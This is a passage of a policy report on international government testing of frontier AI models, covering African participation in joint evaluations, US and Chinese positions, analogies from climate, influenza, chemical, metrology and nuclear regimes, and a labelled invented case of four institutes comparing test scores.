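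- **Independence** asks whether evaluators can choose what to test, publish the results and continue without anyone else's approval.

Authority over test design has two levels. One institute may set the rules, including what counts as harm and which AI judge to use, while another contributes tasks or translations under those rules. Kenya gained authority between the two 2025 exercises, moving from scoring Kiswahili answers to writing tasks, but it stayed at the second level.

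Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten members did in each of the three exercises. There are 29 records rather than 30 because the United States was absent from the third exercise. Seven records show no role, because the report on the 2024 pilot names only the three institutes that led it. The table gives the totals, along with each member's number of authors on the July 2025 report, a rough measure of how many staff each member committed.

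| Network member | Exercises with a known role | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Authors, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | absent |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
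| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Canada translated, scored and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi, much as Kenya did in Kiswahili. Canada is a rich country, so national income cannot fully explain why some states run models and others do not. The number of staff does not explain it either, since Canada had nine authors in July 2025 and the EU AI Office, which ran hacking tests, had four.

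Australia, France, South Korea and Kenya did not lead the July exercise, but each contributed substantially to its design. Of these four members, only Kenya did not run models. Its tasks went through Singapore's platform and scoring system, although Kiswahili was among the languages in which the AI judges were least reliable. Kenya's participants were best placed to notice the judges' mistakes but had little control over the judging.

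When the Panel describes joint results, it should state who ran the model as well as which members took part. Nine members took part in July 2025, but in the strand on fraud and data leaks, Singapore ran the main tests for every language, so a fault in its software could have affected all of them. A few members repeated parts of the test with other settings.

Running everything on one platform avoids software differences like those in the 2024 pilot, although the institutes also discovered their errors through those differences. The Network could keep one common run for comparability and have a second member repeat a sample of it.

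### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues also examined African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They started with more than 200 sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects, which fall into three patterns:

| Pattern | Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the resources | Projects | African participants' independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, wholly or mostly | Outsiders | Kenya's part in the two 2025 exercises; a Georgia Tech study of medical advice; a Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | None or minimal in the exercises; not assessed in the other two |
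| Dependent innovation | African team | Outsiders, or no models run | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench (language benchmarks); two reviews of existing work | Partial for the benchmarks; the reviews controlled only their own analysis |
| Constrained independence | African team | African team, wholly or partly | Sunbird AI (speech recognition); SAfriSenti (sentiment in tweets); Lelapa AI (a small language model) | High for the first two, partial for Lelapa AI |

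Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans from 120 patients for the ultrasound study, and researchers in Spain did all the computing on one ordinary graphics card. A shortage of hardware therefore cannot explain why the hospitals had no part in the analysis. Adan and colleagues blame missing expertise, weak institutions and a lack of authority over the project.

An African research community designed Uhura and translated its questions into six African languages, but tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, partly with free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team published independently, but either company could have ended its access. IrokoBench relied on five short-term sources of money and computing. None of the access programmes these projects used renews automatically, and the commercial ones do not disclose their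 rules on what researchers may publish.

Sunbird AI in Uganda came closest to full independence. A foundation grant paid for its processor time, about 20 hours. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti had no specific outside funding and relied on volunteers. Independence cost little in both cases, but the teams worked with narrow systems for African languages. Testing whether a frontier model can break into a company's network needs more specialists and computing power, so these cases are weak evidence that a small budget would be enough.

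The link between resources and independence is also partly a matter of definition, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The cases add the finding that African teams were never more than partly independent when they controlled the design but not the resources.

The study's evidence comes entirely from documents, and a report may describe the leader's work more fully than a participant's, so Kenya or Canada may have run models without anyone recording it. Either country could also have chosen its role. Three researchers agreed on each classification by discussion, twelve projects are too few for statistics, and the two 2025 exercises appear in both sets of data. The study therefore supports the modest claim that, according to the published record, several members contributed to tests they did not control.

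Adan and colleagues propose that each member lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and receive computing power and model access directly under written multi-year terms. Members could also publish separately and keep using the tools they helped build. Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power. Providing that computing power would probably be the cheapest way for the Network to gain another independent tester.

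### The Panel's brief and an African institute

Governments say they want this capacity. Tanner and colleagues report that, in more than 1,500 written submissions sent to the organisers before the Global Dialogue in Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Testing serves both priorities, because without the capacity to test a system, a state cannot tell whether it is safe for its people.

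In its second thematic brief, published on 22 November 2026, the Panel concluded that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). They can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or build narrow systems for particular tasks. The Panel described data as the layer with the highest reuse value and the least investment. Good language models need not be expensive if a country combines open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

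The Panel found that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the Panel's response, which is that native speakers can help write test sets that show how a system performs in their own language and setting. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) adds that more than 1,000 languages already have some of the foundations they need.

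This advice is practical for a state with little money. A few teachers, nurses and linguists can write a set of questions, and the country can reuse them on every new model without owning a data centre. The results would also be new to the Panel, since institutes in London and Washington are unlikely to produce them. But such a test mostly covers quality and refusals, and would not measure whether a model can attack the country's power grid.

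The Panel also wrote that countries which build narrower systems can sidestep many AI risks. This is true of risks from the systems a country itself uses, but a criminal abroad could still use a frontier model to attack one of its banks. So even a country that never deploys such a model has reason to want test results on it.

States could share the cost of testing through a regional institute. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, propose an African AI Safety Institute, an early-warning system with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union safety forum. They found that only 26.8% of the African states they measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

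Segun and colleagues also wrote that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute, although Kenya was already a member of the Network. But Adan and colleagues treat Kenya's institute as a standing body. Adan and Joanna Wiaterek worked on both papers. The two descriptions may reflect different dates or different ideas of what counts as dedicated. Either way, an African institute could build on Kenya's staff and on the language teams behind AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages. Its members would still have to agree on which languages and risks to test first, and whether it could publish a result that embarrassed one of them.

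The UN is supporting similar efforts through a network on AI capacity-building. By the time of an AI summit in India earlier in 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions for it, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. By November it had 27 centres in five regions (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). The network covers AI capacity in general, so a centre could train officials without testing any models. Gill told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that countries need some indication of what national evaluation capacity they should have, which could help close this gap.

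Funding is less certain. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the summit's final declaration named no donors, according to *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* in the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung. Participants in Barbados also proposed shared regional pools of processors, according to Xinhua. Such a pool would suit testing because an institute needs many processors for a few weeks after a major model release and few at other times.

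### The United States

Many more states take part in UN discussions of AI than in testing it. In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the Panel's members, two voted against and two abstained, according to the South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. American participation, by contrast, has declined.

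The United States co-led the Network's first exercise in 2024 and ran its largest language test. Its only recorded contribution to the February 2025 exercise was comments on the analysis of hacking tests, and it took no part in the July 2025 exercise. The new priorities that the Commerce Secretary gave the American institute a month earlier may be part of the reason. But the United States has not left the Network, whose guidance draws heavily on an American draft. In July 2026 it tested Kimi K3 with Britain. It seems to prefer writing methods and working with one close ally to testing in a large group.

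The United States took part in the Geneva Dialogue at working level. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The US government has put more effort into Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. The group had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a related statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

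Pax Silica is about supply, and many of its members want reassurance that they will keep their access to American models, according to participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. A government in that position may hesitate to publish an unflattering test of an American model. The Panel could therefore find that even states able to test these models are reluctant to do so publicly.

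### China

China is outside the Network but has its own evaluation bodies, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. In July 2026, CAICT launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems at a UN summit in Geneva on beneficial uses of AI. The initiative, which invites organisations worldwide to pool their testing capabilities and benchmarks, overlaps with the Network's work.

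Another is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Its head, Zeng Yi, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the World Internet Conference's report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026). CAICT staff and experts from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent contributed, so companies that build AI models helped write about how governments should evaluate them.

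The report used public information to assess 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report cautioned against treating its sample as a ranking. It also called for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable", an aim much like the Network's. Chinese and Western experts seem to want similar things from a test result, so distrust between their governments is probably a bigger obstacle to cooperation than disagreement about methods.

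China is also building a wider organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025 with tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, none of them Western and few of them African. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. An American and a European think tank helped organise that discussion, so a Chinese or Kazakh official might describe the organisation differently. The agreement covers AI cooperation generally, and the organisation's stated aim of helping countries build their own capability could attract states that the Network has not invited.

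Countries outside both camps have their own plans. In September 2026 South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed that BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, set up a mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. iAfrica's *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI* reports that South Africa had no national AI policy at the time. Its government had withdrawn a draft in April because it cited invented academic papers.

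The UN is the only one of these forums that routinely includes both the United States and China. Berliner Zeitung reported that neither had visibly committed to the framework Guterres called for in Barbados.

### What ten jurisdictions leave out

Some test results hold across countries. A model that can turn a browser flaw into a working attack in London can also do so in Lagos, so repeating the test in all 193 UN member states would add little. Results about refusals, languages and everyday use are harder to apply elsewhere because they depend on the user, the language and the purpose.

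A simple invented example shows how much an average could hide. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of risky requests in the languages that institutes test, and to 40% in other languages. If a quarter of its users speak the other languages, the true rate is:

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 40% = 17.5%

A UN report based only on the institutes' tests would give 10%. The gap would be largest for the countries least able to discover it. The Network has tested models in languages from outside its membership, such as Telugu and Hindi, but without an Indian institute. Its 2024 pilot included Yoruba and Swahili with no documented African role.

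The choice of which risks to test for matters too. Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, a research organisation, distinguishes what a model can do from what happens when an institution uses it. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) gives examples including credit scores that shut informal workers out of loans and a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested. A model could pass every test for dangerous abilities and still cause these harms. Orembo also reports that Costa Rica's science minister said in Geneva that when a few places hold the infrastructure, they also hold the evidence about its risks.

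Tests of dangerous abilities are still useful to poorer countries, which may have weaker defences against an attack. But Orembo's point means that the Panel would also need evidence that frontier testers do not collect, from public services, courts and hospitals. Some of it may come from a Global South AI Safety Report, which a network of researchers plans to publish in time for the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

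When only a few states test models, people also have less trust in correct findings, because China can dismiss an American or British test of a Chinese model as politically motivated.

### Why Chinese models are not missing

One reply to these worries is that a UN report needs data on the important models, and it matters little which governments supply it. Although China is not in the Network, the evidence still includes Chinese systems, because any capable institute can test open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 without the developer's permission.

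Running public benchmarks on a model's files is a good way to test hacking and other abilities. It is also the easiest way to settle a dispute between rival governments. If CAICT or Kenya's institute ran the same benchmark on the same files and got the same score as the US, readers who distrust Washington would have a reason to believe the result.

The reply depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models, but Tanner and colleagues' participants saw a shift towards staged, partly open releases. If Chinese developers keep their strongest models closed, the Network's members will have no agreement under which to test them.

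Chinese institutes can test American open-weight models, but they can test the leading closed ones only as ordinary customers. No Chinese body has the early access that Britain has, and the United States has at times withheld some models from all foreigners. Published tests would therefore continue to cover Chinese models disproportionately.

Tests of Chinese models by other countries cannot show how those models behave inside Chinese products, where companies add filters and tools. They also don't show how people in the 158 UN member states outside the Network use AI from either country. The Panel needs testers in more places to learn that, even if most of them never run a cyber range.

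## Arrangements that could join national tests to UN reports

When only a few states can test AI models, the rest have little reason to trust the results. Other fields have had the same problem and found ways for one country to rely on another's laboratory. The five systems below require very different things of national bodies. For example, a climate research centre only has to publish its data, while a state that accepts nuclear inspections has to let foreign officials into its plants.

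### Climate models and the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research but does none of its own, much like the UN's AI Panel. Much of its evidence on future warming comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which climate scientists started in 1995. Dozens of research centres, mostly funded by governments, run the same experiments on their own computer models of the climate. In one experiment, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, and in another it quadruples at once. The centres share their results in a common format in an open archive.

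Nobody certifies climate modelling centres, but outside researchers check them by comparing their models with one another and with thermometer records going back to the 19th century. Several recent models warmed faster than other evidence supported, so in its 2021 report the IPCC used observations to narrow the range of projected warming rather than simply averaging the models. Confidentiality is rarely an issue because the data are public.

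AI institutes could copy climate scientists' fixed set of experiments and shared format. But climate scientists can test their models against a long record of real temperatures, and nobody has a similar record for an AI model's ability to help with a weapon. Climate centres also run their own models and want other scientists to use the results, while AI institutes test products that belong to someone else.

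The IPCC would also be a poor model because it is slow. Its 195 member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) puts the whole process at five to seven years and notes that critics have accused the IPCC of making optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. The AI Panel avoids the delay of line-by-line approval because governments do not approve its text.

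### The WHO's influenza laboratories

Influenza viruses change constantly, so experts advise vaccine makers twice a year on which strains to use. They rely on a network of laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated since 1952. National influenza centres in more than 120 countries collect samples from patients, identify the viruses and send a selection to a few specialised laboratories for closer study.

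The network standardises laboratory methods and supplies members with standard reagents and reference panels. Governments nominate their national centres and WHO recognises them. WHO sends the centres coded samples whose contents it knows and checks their answers. National centres keep patients' names, while laboratories share the viruses' genetic sequences through databases.

Political rivals host some of the specialised laboratories, known as collaborating centres. In April 2026 WHO listed seven of them, including centres in the United States, China and Russia.

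The network also had a serious dispute over fairness in 2007, when Indonesia withheld bird flu samples because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 governments agreed on a framework that has companies give something back, such as a share of their vaccines, when they receive viruses with pandemic potential. Kenya is in a similar position when it writes test tasks that Singapore runs, and it could reasonably ask for computing power in return.

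Flu monitoring differs from AI monitoring mainly because no company owns a flu virus, so a laboratory can study one without a developer's permission. WHO also knows what is in the coded samples it sends to laboratories, but no one can send AI institutes a model whose dangerous abilities are known exactly. And vaccine manufacturers regularly need flu data because they must choose strains by a fixed date. No comparable decision depends on the Panel's yearly report, which makes it easier for a government to stop contributing.

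### Chemical safety tests

The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) spares a company that sells a pesticide in several countries from having to repeat the same safety tests for each regulator. If a laboratory follows the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, the other participating governments must accept the data for assessment. The OECD estimated in 2019 that this saved governments and industry more than €309 million a year.

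The guidelines contain more than 160 test methods. Under the laboratory principles, a named director signs a written study plan, staff record any later change to it, people independent of the study check that it followed the rules, and the laboratory keeps the raw data.

Governments only have to accept the data, and each one still decides which tests it requires and what the results mean. This would suit AI well, because Brazil could accept a British institute's score without accepting Britain's view of the danger.

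Each government in the system appoints an authority that inspects laboratories and compares the raw data from selected studies with the final reports. According to the OECD's *Revised Guides for Compliance Monitoring Procedures for Good Laboratory Practice* (1995), inspectors must have no financial interest in the laboratories or in the companies that commission the tests. A foreign regulator with good reason can ask for an audit of a particular study and have its own inspectors attend.

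The OECD also evaluates each national programme on site every ten years (OECD, *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring*). Evaluators made seven visits in 2022, including to South Korea, India and Argentina. Governments need not accept data from a country that has not passed (OECD, *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes which participate in the Mutual Acceptance Data*). India and Argentina do not belong to the OECD, but the system has been open to non-members since 1997 (OECD, *Mutual Acceptance of Data*).

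Inspectors see trade secrets, so their full reports go only to regulators, the laboratory and the company that commissioned the study, unless the sensitive parts are removed. Other countries' authorities can get a yearly list of the facilities inspected, with the dates and a verdict of "in compliance", "not in compliance" or "pending", and the public can request it. A similar list for AI would show the Panel which institutes' procedures an outsider had inspected, without revealing any test questions.

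The OECD system for chemical tests works because regulators can demand safety data before a product goes on sale, so companies have a strong reason to pay for tests that every country will accept. Most government testing of AI models is voluntary, and a government that refused to accept another's results would lose little. Developers can also update a closed model overnight, whereas a chemical stays the same from one laboratory to the next. The OECD amends its guidelines almost every year, but AI benchmarks may need replacing more often.

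### National measurement institutes

Each country's measurement institute keeps the standards that its factories and laboratories use to calibrate scales, thermometers and other instruments. Since 1999, institutes have recognised one another's calibration certificates under an arrangement that the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up. By 2016 they had registered almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 measurement capabilities, according to the CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016). Anyone can look these up for free in a database described in *The CIPM MRA database (KCDB)*, by the BIPM, the international bureau that supports the arrangement.

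The BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out the rules for comparing institutes' measurements. One institute, called the pilot, writes the protocol and arranges for an object, such as a metal weight, to circulate among the participants. Each institute measures it and reports a value with its uncertainty within six weeks of finishing. A value without a full account of its uncertainty does not go into the report. Institutes may use different equipment and methods, because the aim is to compare what each can do in its own way.

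Several rules prevent participants from quietly adjusting their results. If a result looks odd, the pilot asks the institute to check its figures, but does not reveal how far off the result is or in which direction. If the institute finds no numerical error, the result stands. The participants then discuss a confidential draft that names them all. They cannot withdraw a bad result at this stage unless the cause lies outside their laboratory, such as a fault in the circulated object. The report becomes public once the expert committee approves it.

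If a result contradicts a capability the institute has registered, the institute's regional organisation has 90 days to produce a plan for correcting the problem. If the plan has not worked within six months of the problem's discovery, the organisation must ask for the capability's entry in the database to be greyed out.

The system also lets newcomers take part in a trial mode, in which their results do not count towards the reference value and the database does not name them. Only the most experienced institutes join the central comparisons, usually no more than three from each region when they pass one object around. The others join regional comparisons, ideally alongside at least two institutes that took part in the central comparison, so that readers can link the two sets of results.

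AI institutes could adopt almost all of these rules without a new law. They could also work much faster, because every institute can download an open-weight model on the same day, while a metal object may travel for up to 18 months.

Agreement between AI institutes is weaker evidence than agreement between measurement institutes. Measurement institutes treat the reference value as a close approximation of the true value, but AI institutes may all underestimate a model's abilities because none of their tests elicited them fully. Governments also have more reason to dispute whether a rival's AI model is dangerous than to dispute a measurement of mass.

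### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their uranium and plutonium and keep accounts in an agreed form. IAEA inspectors compare these accounts with their own measurements. They also use seals and cameras, and take dust samples that can reveal undeclared nuclear work.

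The agency must protect the industrial secrets its inspectors learn. In some places, a state can cover sensitive equipment as long as the inspectors can still do their check. The agency publishes its yearly conclusions about states but generally not the detailed findings. Cleared international staff could handle secret AI tests in much the same way.

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can measure plutonium, and the agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, but no equivalent figure exists for AI. Checking for missing material can reveal a theft of plutonium, but it would not reveal that someone had copied an AI model, because the original stays in place.

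The treaty also provides for the least inspection in the United States and China, where an AI agency would have to begin because it would have most to inspect there. Both are among the five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer.

### Linking the Network to the Panel

None of these systems covers AI, but several authors have proposed arrangements that borrow from them. The simplest proposal, in Rebecca Finlay's *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), would connect two existing bodies by linking the institutes' work with the Panel's. Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI and co-led a session on safe AI at the Geneva Dialogue, compared today's policymakers to people regulating road safety without crash tests or an agreed definition of a car. The Network already works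 on measurement, and a link to the Panel would give more of the world a say in what to measure and how.

Finlay did not describe how the link would work, but it could start modestly, without a new mandate. Each institute could name a contact for the Panel and send it every published report, and the Panel could tell the Network which languages or risks it has too little evidence on.

Politics is the main obstacle. The United States says its membership of the Network serves partly to counter authoritarian influence, so China could portray a formal link as Western influence over a UN body. Most results would also come from Britain and the United States, so the Panel would depend on what those two governments chose to publish. A link limited to test methods would provoke less suspicion but leave the Panel without the scores.

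### Two reports instead of one

Pouget and colleagues wrote their paper after the American think tank Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford research group held a workshop in July 2024, before the Panel existed. They argued that no single body could be fast, scientifically rigorous and open to every government at once. Including more governments slows the work down, and relying on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information, which companies hold.

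One proposal is to produce two reports. The UN would publish a broad one every few years, and governments would help draft it so that they would accept its findings. Independent scientists would write a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year. The UN could sign a memorandum formally requesting the narrower report as an input to the broad one.

The yearly report would need a permanent host, and Pouget and colleagues rated three:

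| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The Network's "strong" rating now looks too generous. Pouget and colleagues expected few dramatic disagreements among a small group of friendly countries doing technical work. Since then, the United States has stayed out of a joint exercise and temporarily asked developers not to share new models with the British institute.

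Governments took only part of this advice. They created a Panel of independent experts that reports every year. The International AI Safety Report continues separately and has narrowed its scope, partly to complement the Panel. The two reports now divide the work roughly as Pouget and colleagues wanted, but neither is the slow, government-drafted report they wanted from the UN.

The Panel is closer to another model Pouget and colleagues examined, the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation. Governments send that committee data and comment on its drafts, but they don't approve its reports. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science changes slowly and only 31 countries sit on the committee. The Panel does not receive data from governments. When the General Assembly reviews the Panel, it could ask governments to send the Panel AI test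 results.

The main objection to the UN half of the plan is that its reports would be too slow. A report that took several years would be of little use for tracking models, and even a yearly one would be late. Another problem, raised by Pouget and colleagues, is that if the UN relied too heavily on a single outside report, some states might feel excluded and reject the UN's findings as well.

### Shared terms and test methods first

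Chatham House, a British think tank, prefers to start with what rival governments can accept. Its *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, an idea Costa Rica raised in Geneva. Groups of willing countries would agree on terms, comparable classes of risk, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in several languages. Chatham House argues that these technical steps are possible even as political tension grows, and that common evaluation methods would spare developers in poorer countries from paying for the same certification twice.

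According to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a study launched in Geneva found that the approaches of eight jurisdictions, including the United States, China, the EU, India and Brazil, were converging on testing before release and incident reporting, among other things. But governments can agree that models should be tested and still disagree about which tests to use.

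Chatham House accepts that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China, and warns that a badly handled effort could fragment the rules further. Risk classes are also political, since two governments may agree on what a cyberattack is but disagree about whether a chatbot that criticises their leaders is unsafe. Testing in several languages by 2027 would be ambitious, given how unreliable AI judges were in Telugu and Kiswahili.

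This is probably the easiest proposal to carry out, and the others would need its output. By itself, it would produce no test results.

### An international agency with access to laboratories

The most ambitious proposals would give an international body direct access to AI developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described an agency that would set safety standards, monitor whether states and companies follow them, and help countries share the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the Network in five phases:

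1. The institutes test the newest models.
2. They build ways to share data and run joint tests.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at their AI summits.
4. Monitors compare companies' published promises with independent findings.
5. Auditors begin trial inspections of data centres.

States would have a reason to join, because only those with a certified system of regulation could import the most advanced chips.

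Belfield answered three criticisms of the comparison with the IAEA. To critics who said that states do not agree on the risks, he replied that evaluations would supply the missing evidence. To those who objected that software, unlike uranium, is intangible, he replied that training a frontier model takes enormous, visible data centres that inspectors can monitor. Critics also called the IAEA a failure, but he wrote that most assessments find it remarkably successful.

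The first reply depends on institutes publishing their results, which the American centre largely stopped doing in 2026. The second depends on computing power continuing to drive progress, and Belfield acknowledged that better algorithms would weaken the case. Inspecting a data centre would also not show what the finished model can do, and the model can run on much smaller machines. The incentive also has a political drawback, because American companies design most advanced chips and Washington would therefore control the reward for joining.

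Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, proposed a smaller start in July 2026. A UN unit would evaluate models using resources the UN already has, such as its International Computing Centre. Developers would extend their voluntary agreements with Britain and the United States to this unit. He asked why two countries should have this assurance and the other 191 should not. Companies would gain a credential that more governments trust, and avoid separate deals with each government.

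Accascina admits that neither the United States nor China seems keen to open its laboratories, but points out that an atomic agency looked just as unlikely in 1953 and existed four years later. That agency did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to submit their weapons programmes, which weakens the precedent, and four years is a long time in AI. A new unit would have to recruit scarce specialists and protect unreleased models from spies, but the General Assembly has so far told the UN to support the Panel within existing resources.

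### An illustrative case: four institutes test an open-weight model

The following case is invented. It uses the measurement institutes' rules to show how far a test result could travel today.

Early in 2027, a company publishes the parameters of a powerful new model. Four institutes agree to test how well the model can exploit known software flaws. Institutes A, B and C are Network members, and A acts as the pilot. Institute D is from a country outside the Network and has never joined a comparison.

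Institute A drafts a protocol, and the others approve it before anyone runs the model. The protocol sets the prompt, tools, token limit and scoring code. The institutes write a pool of 1,600 similar tasks, and each takes a different 400 at random. All four download the model and confirm that their files are identical. They also run a second test with their own best prompts and will publish those results separately from the comparison.

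Institute A reports 52% of its tasks answered correctly, B reports 49%, C reports 50% and D reports 38%. A asks D to check its own figures without saying what looks wrong. D finds no numerical error, so its result stays at 38%.

The protocol defines the reference value as the average of the results that agree with one another:

(52 + 49 + 50) / 3 = 50.3%

With 400 tasks, each of those three scores has a margin of error of about 5 points. The margin for their average is smaller:

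5.0 / √3 = 2.9 points

The report then gives each institute's distance from the reference value:

| Institute | Score, % | Distance from the reference value, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | +1.7 ± 4.1 |
| B | 49 | −1.3 ± 4.1 |
| C | 50 | −0.3 ± 4.1 |
| D | 38 | −12.3 ± 5.6 |
| D, follow-up test | 48 | −2.3 ± 5.8 |

Chance cannot reasonably explain D's first result. The institutes read D's records together and find that its cloud provider was cutting off long answers. The fault was in D's own setup, so D may not withdraw the score. It can ask for a follow-up test with one partner, as measurement institutes do, and that test gives a score of 48%. The final report includes both scores.

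The institutes publish a common record with the details another tester would need, including whether the model passed each numbered task. The Panel then cites this record in its yearly report or a brief, where it can write that institutes in four countries, one of them outside the Network, found that the model solves about half of these tasks. D's mistake makes the finding more credible, because readers can see that the comparison caught the error and that nobody hid it.

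Most of these steps need no new mandate:

| Step | Possible now? | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Network members choose a model and a pilot | Yes, as in their three joint exercises | No institute has to take part |
| An institute outside the Network joins | Yes, if the members agree | Members may distrust its government |
| Each institute runs the model itself | Yes, with enough computing power | Some institutes, including Kenya's, have no documented computing power of their own |
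| They publish a common record | Yes, if each government allows it | Officials can halt publication, as in the United States in June 2026 |
| The Panel cites the record and questions the testers | Yes | The record may come out after the Panel's deadline |
| The institutes repeat the test on every important new model | Yes, but only voluntarily | Money, staff and changing priorities |
| A UN office collects the results and asks about missing ones | No | Governments would have to create and fund it |
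| UN staff inspect private tasks and full records | No | Governments would have to agree on access and security clearance |
| The Panel advises governments to restrict the model | No | The Panel may inform policy but not prescribe it |

The Panel could therefore receive a sound result on an open-weight model without any vote at the UN.

### A closed model before release

Now suppose the model is closed and the developer plans to release it in a month. The institutes cannot download it, so the developer decides who may test it. Britain and the United States have agreements with the leading American companies, but institutes C and D probably don't. The institutes might also have to replace any private tasks they run on the developer's servers.

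The developer may change the model between testing and release, so a score could apply to a version that nobody uses. Confidentiality terms may also delay publication. The United States now has a classified process for assessing models' hacking ability.

A government can also cut off access. According to Accascina, American export controls made Anthropic's most capable model unavailable to all users. Two weeks later the US Commerce Department let the company offer it to about 100 American organisations. A UN unit that had an agreement with the company could still have been unable to test the model.

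The measurement institutes' method of linking comparisons offers a partial answer. Suppose the British and American institutes test the open-weight model alongside two other institutes, then test the closed model without them. If all four get much the same results in the first comparison, readers elsewhere have some reason to trust the British and American scores for the closed model, even though nobody else could repeat that test.

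The link would not reveal every problem. A and B might be worse at drawing out the closed model's abilities, or their governments might both prefer to understate a result. C and D could check part of the result after release by running the public tasks through the company's ordinary paid service. If the model scored much higher than it had for A and B, the earlier result would be in doubt. A lower score would be less informative, because the public version has filters that may block some of the tasks.

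Institutes could also act as what Pouget and colleagues call trusted intermediaries, which receive confidential data from companies and remove or combine the sensitive parts before passing the rest on. For example, Britain could publish on release day whether a model had completed its test on a simulated company network, and the Panel could cite the result. The other 191 UN member states would still depend on two governments for the result, and the Panel would learn it no earlier than the public.

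Britain would need the developer's consent to publish on a fixed date. It could seek Google DeepMind's consent, for example, through a binding agreement, which their memorandum allows.
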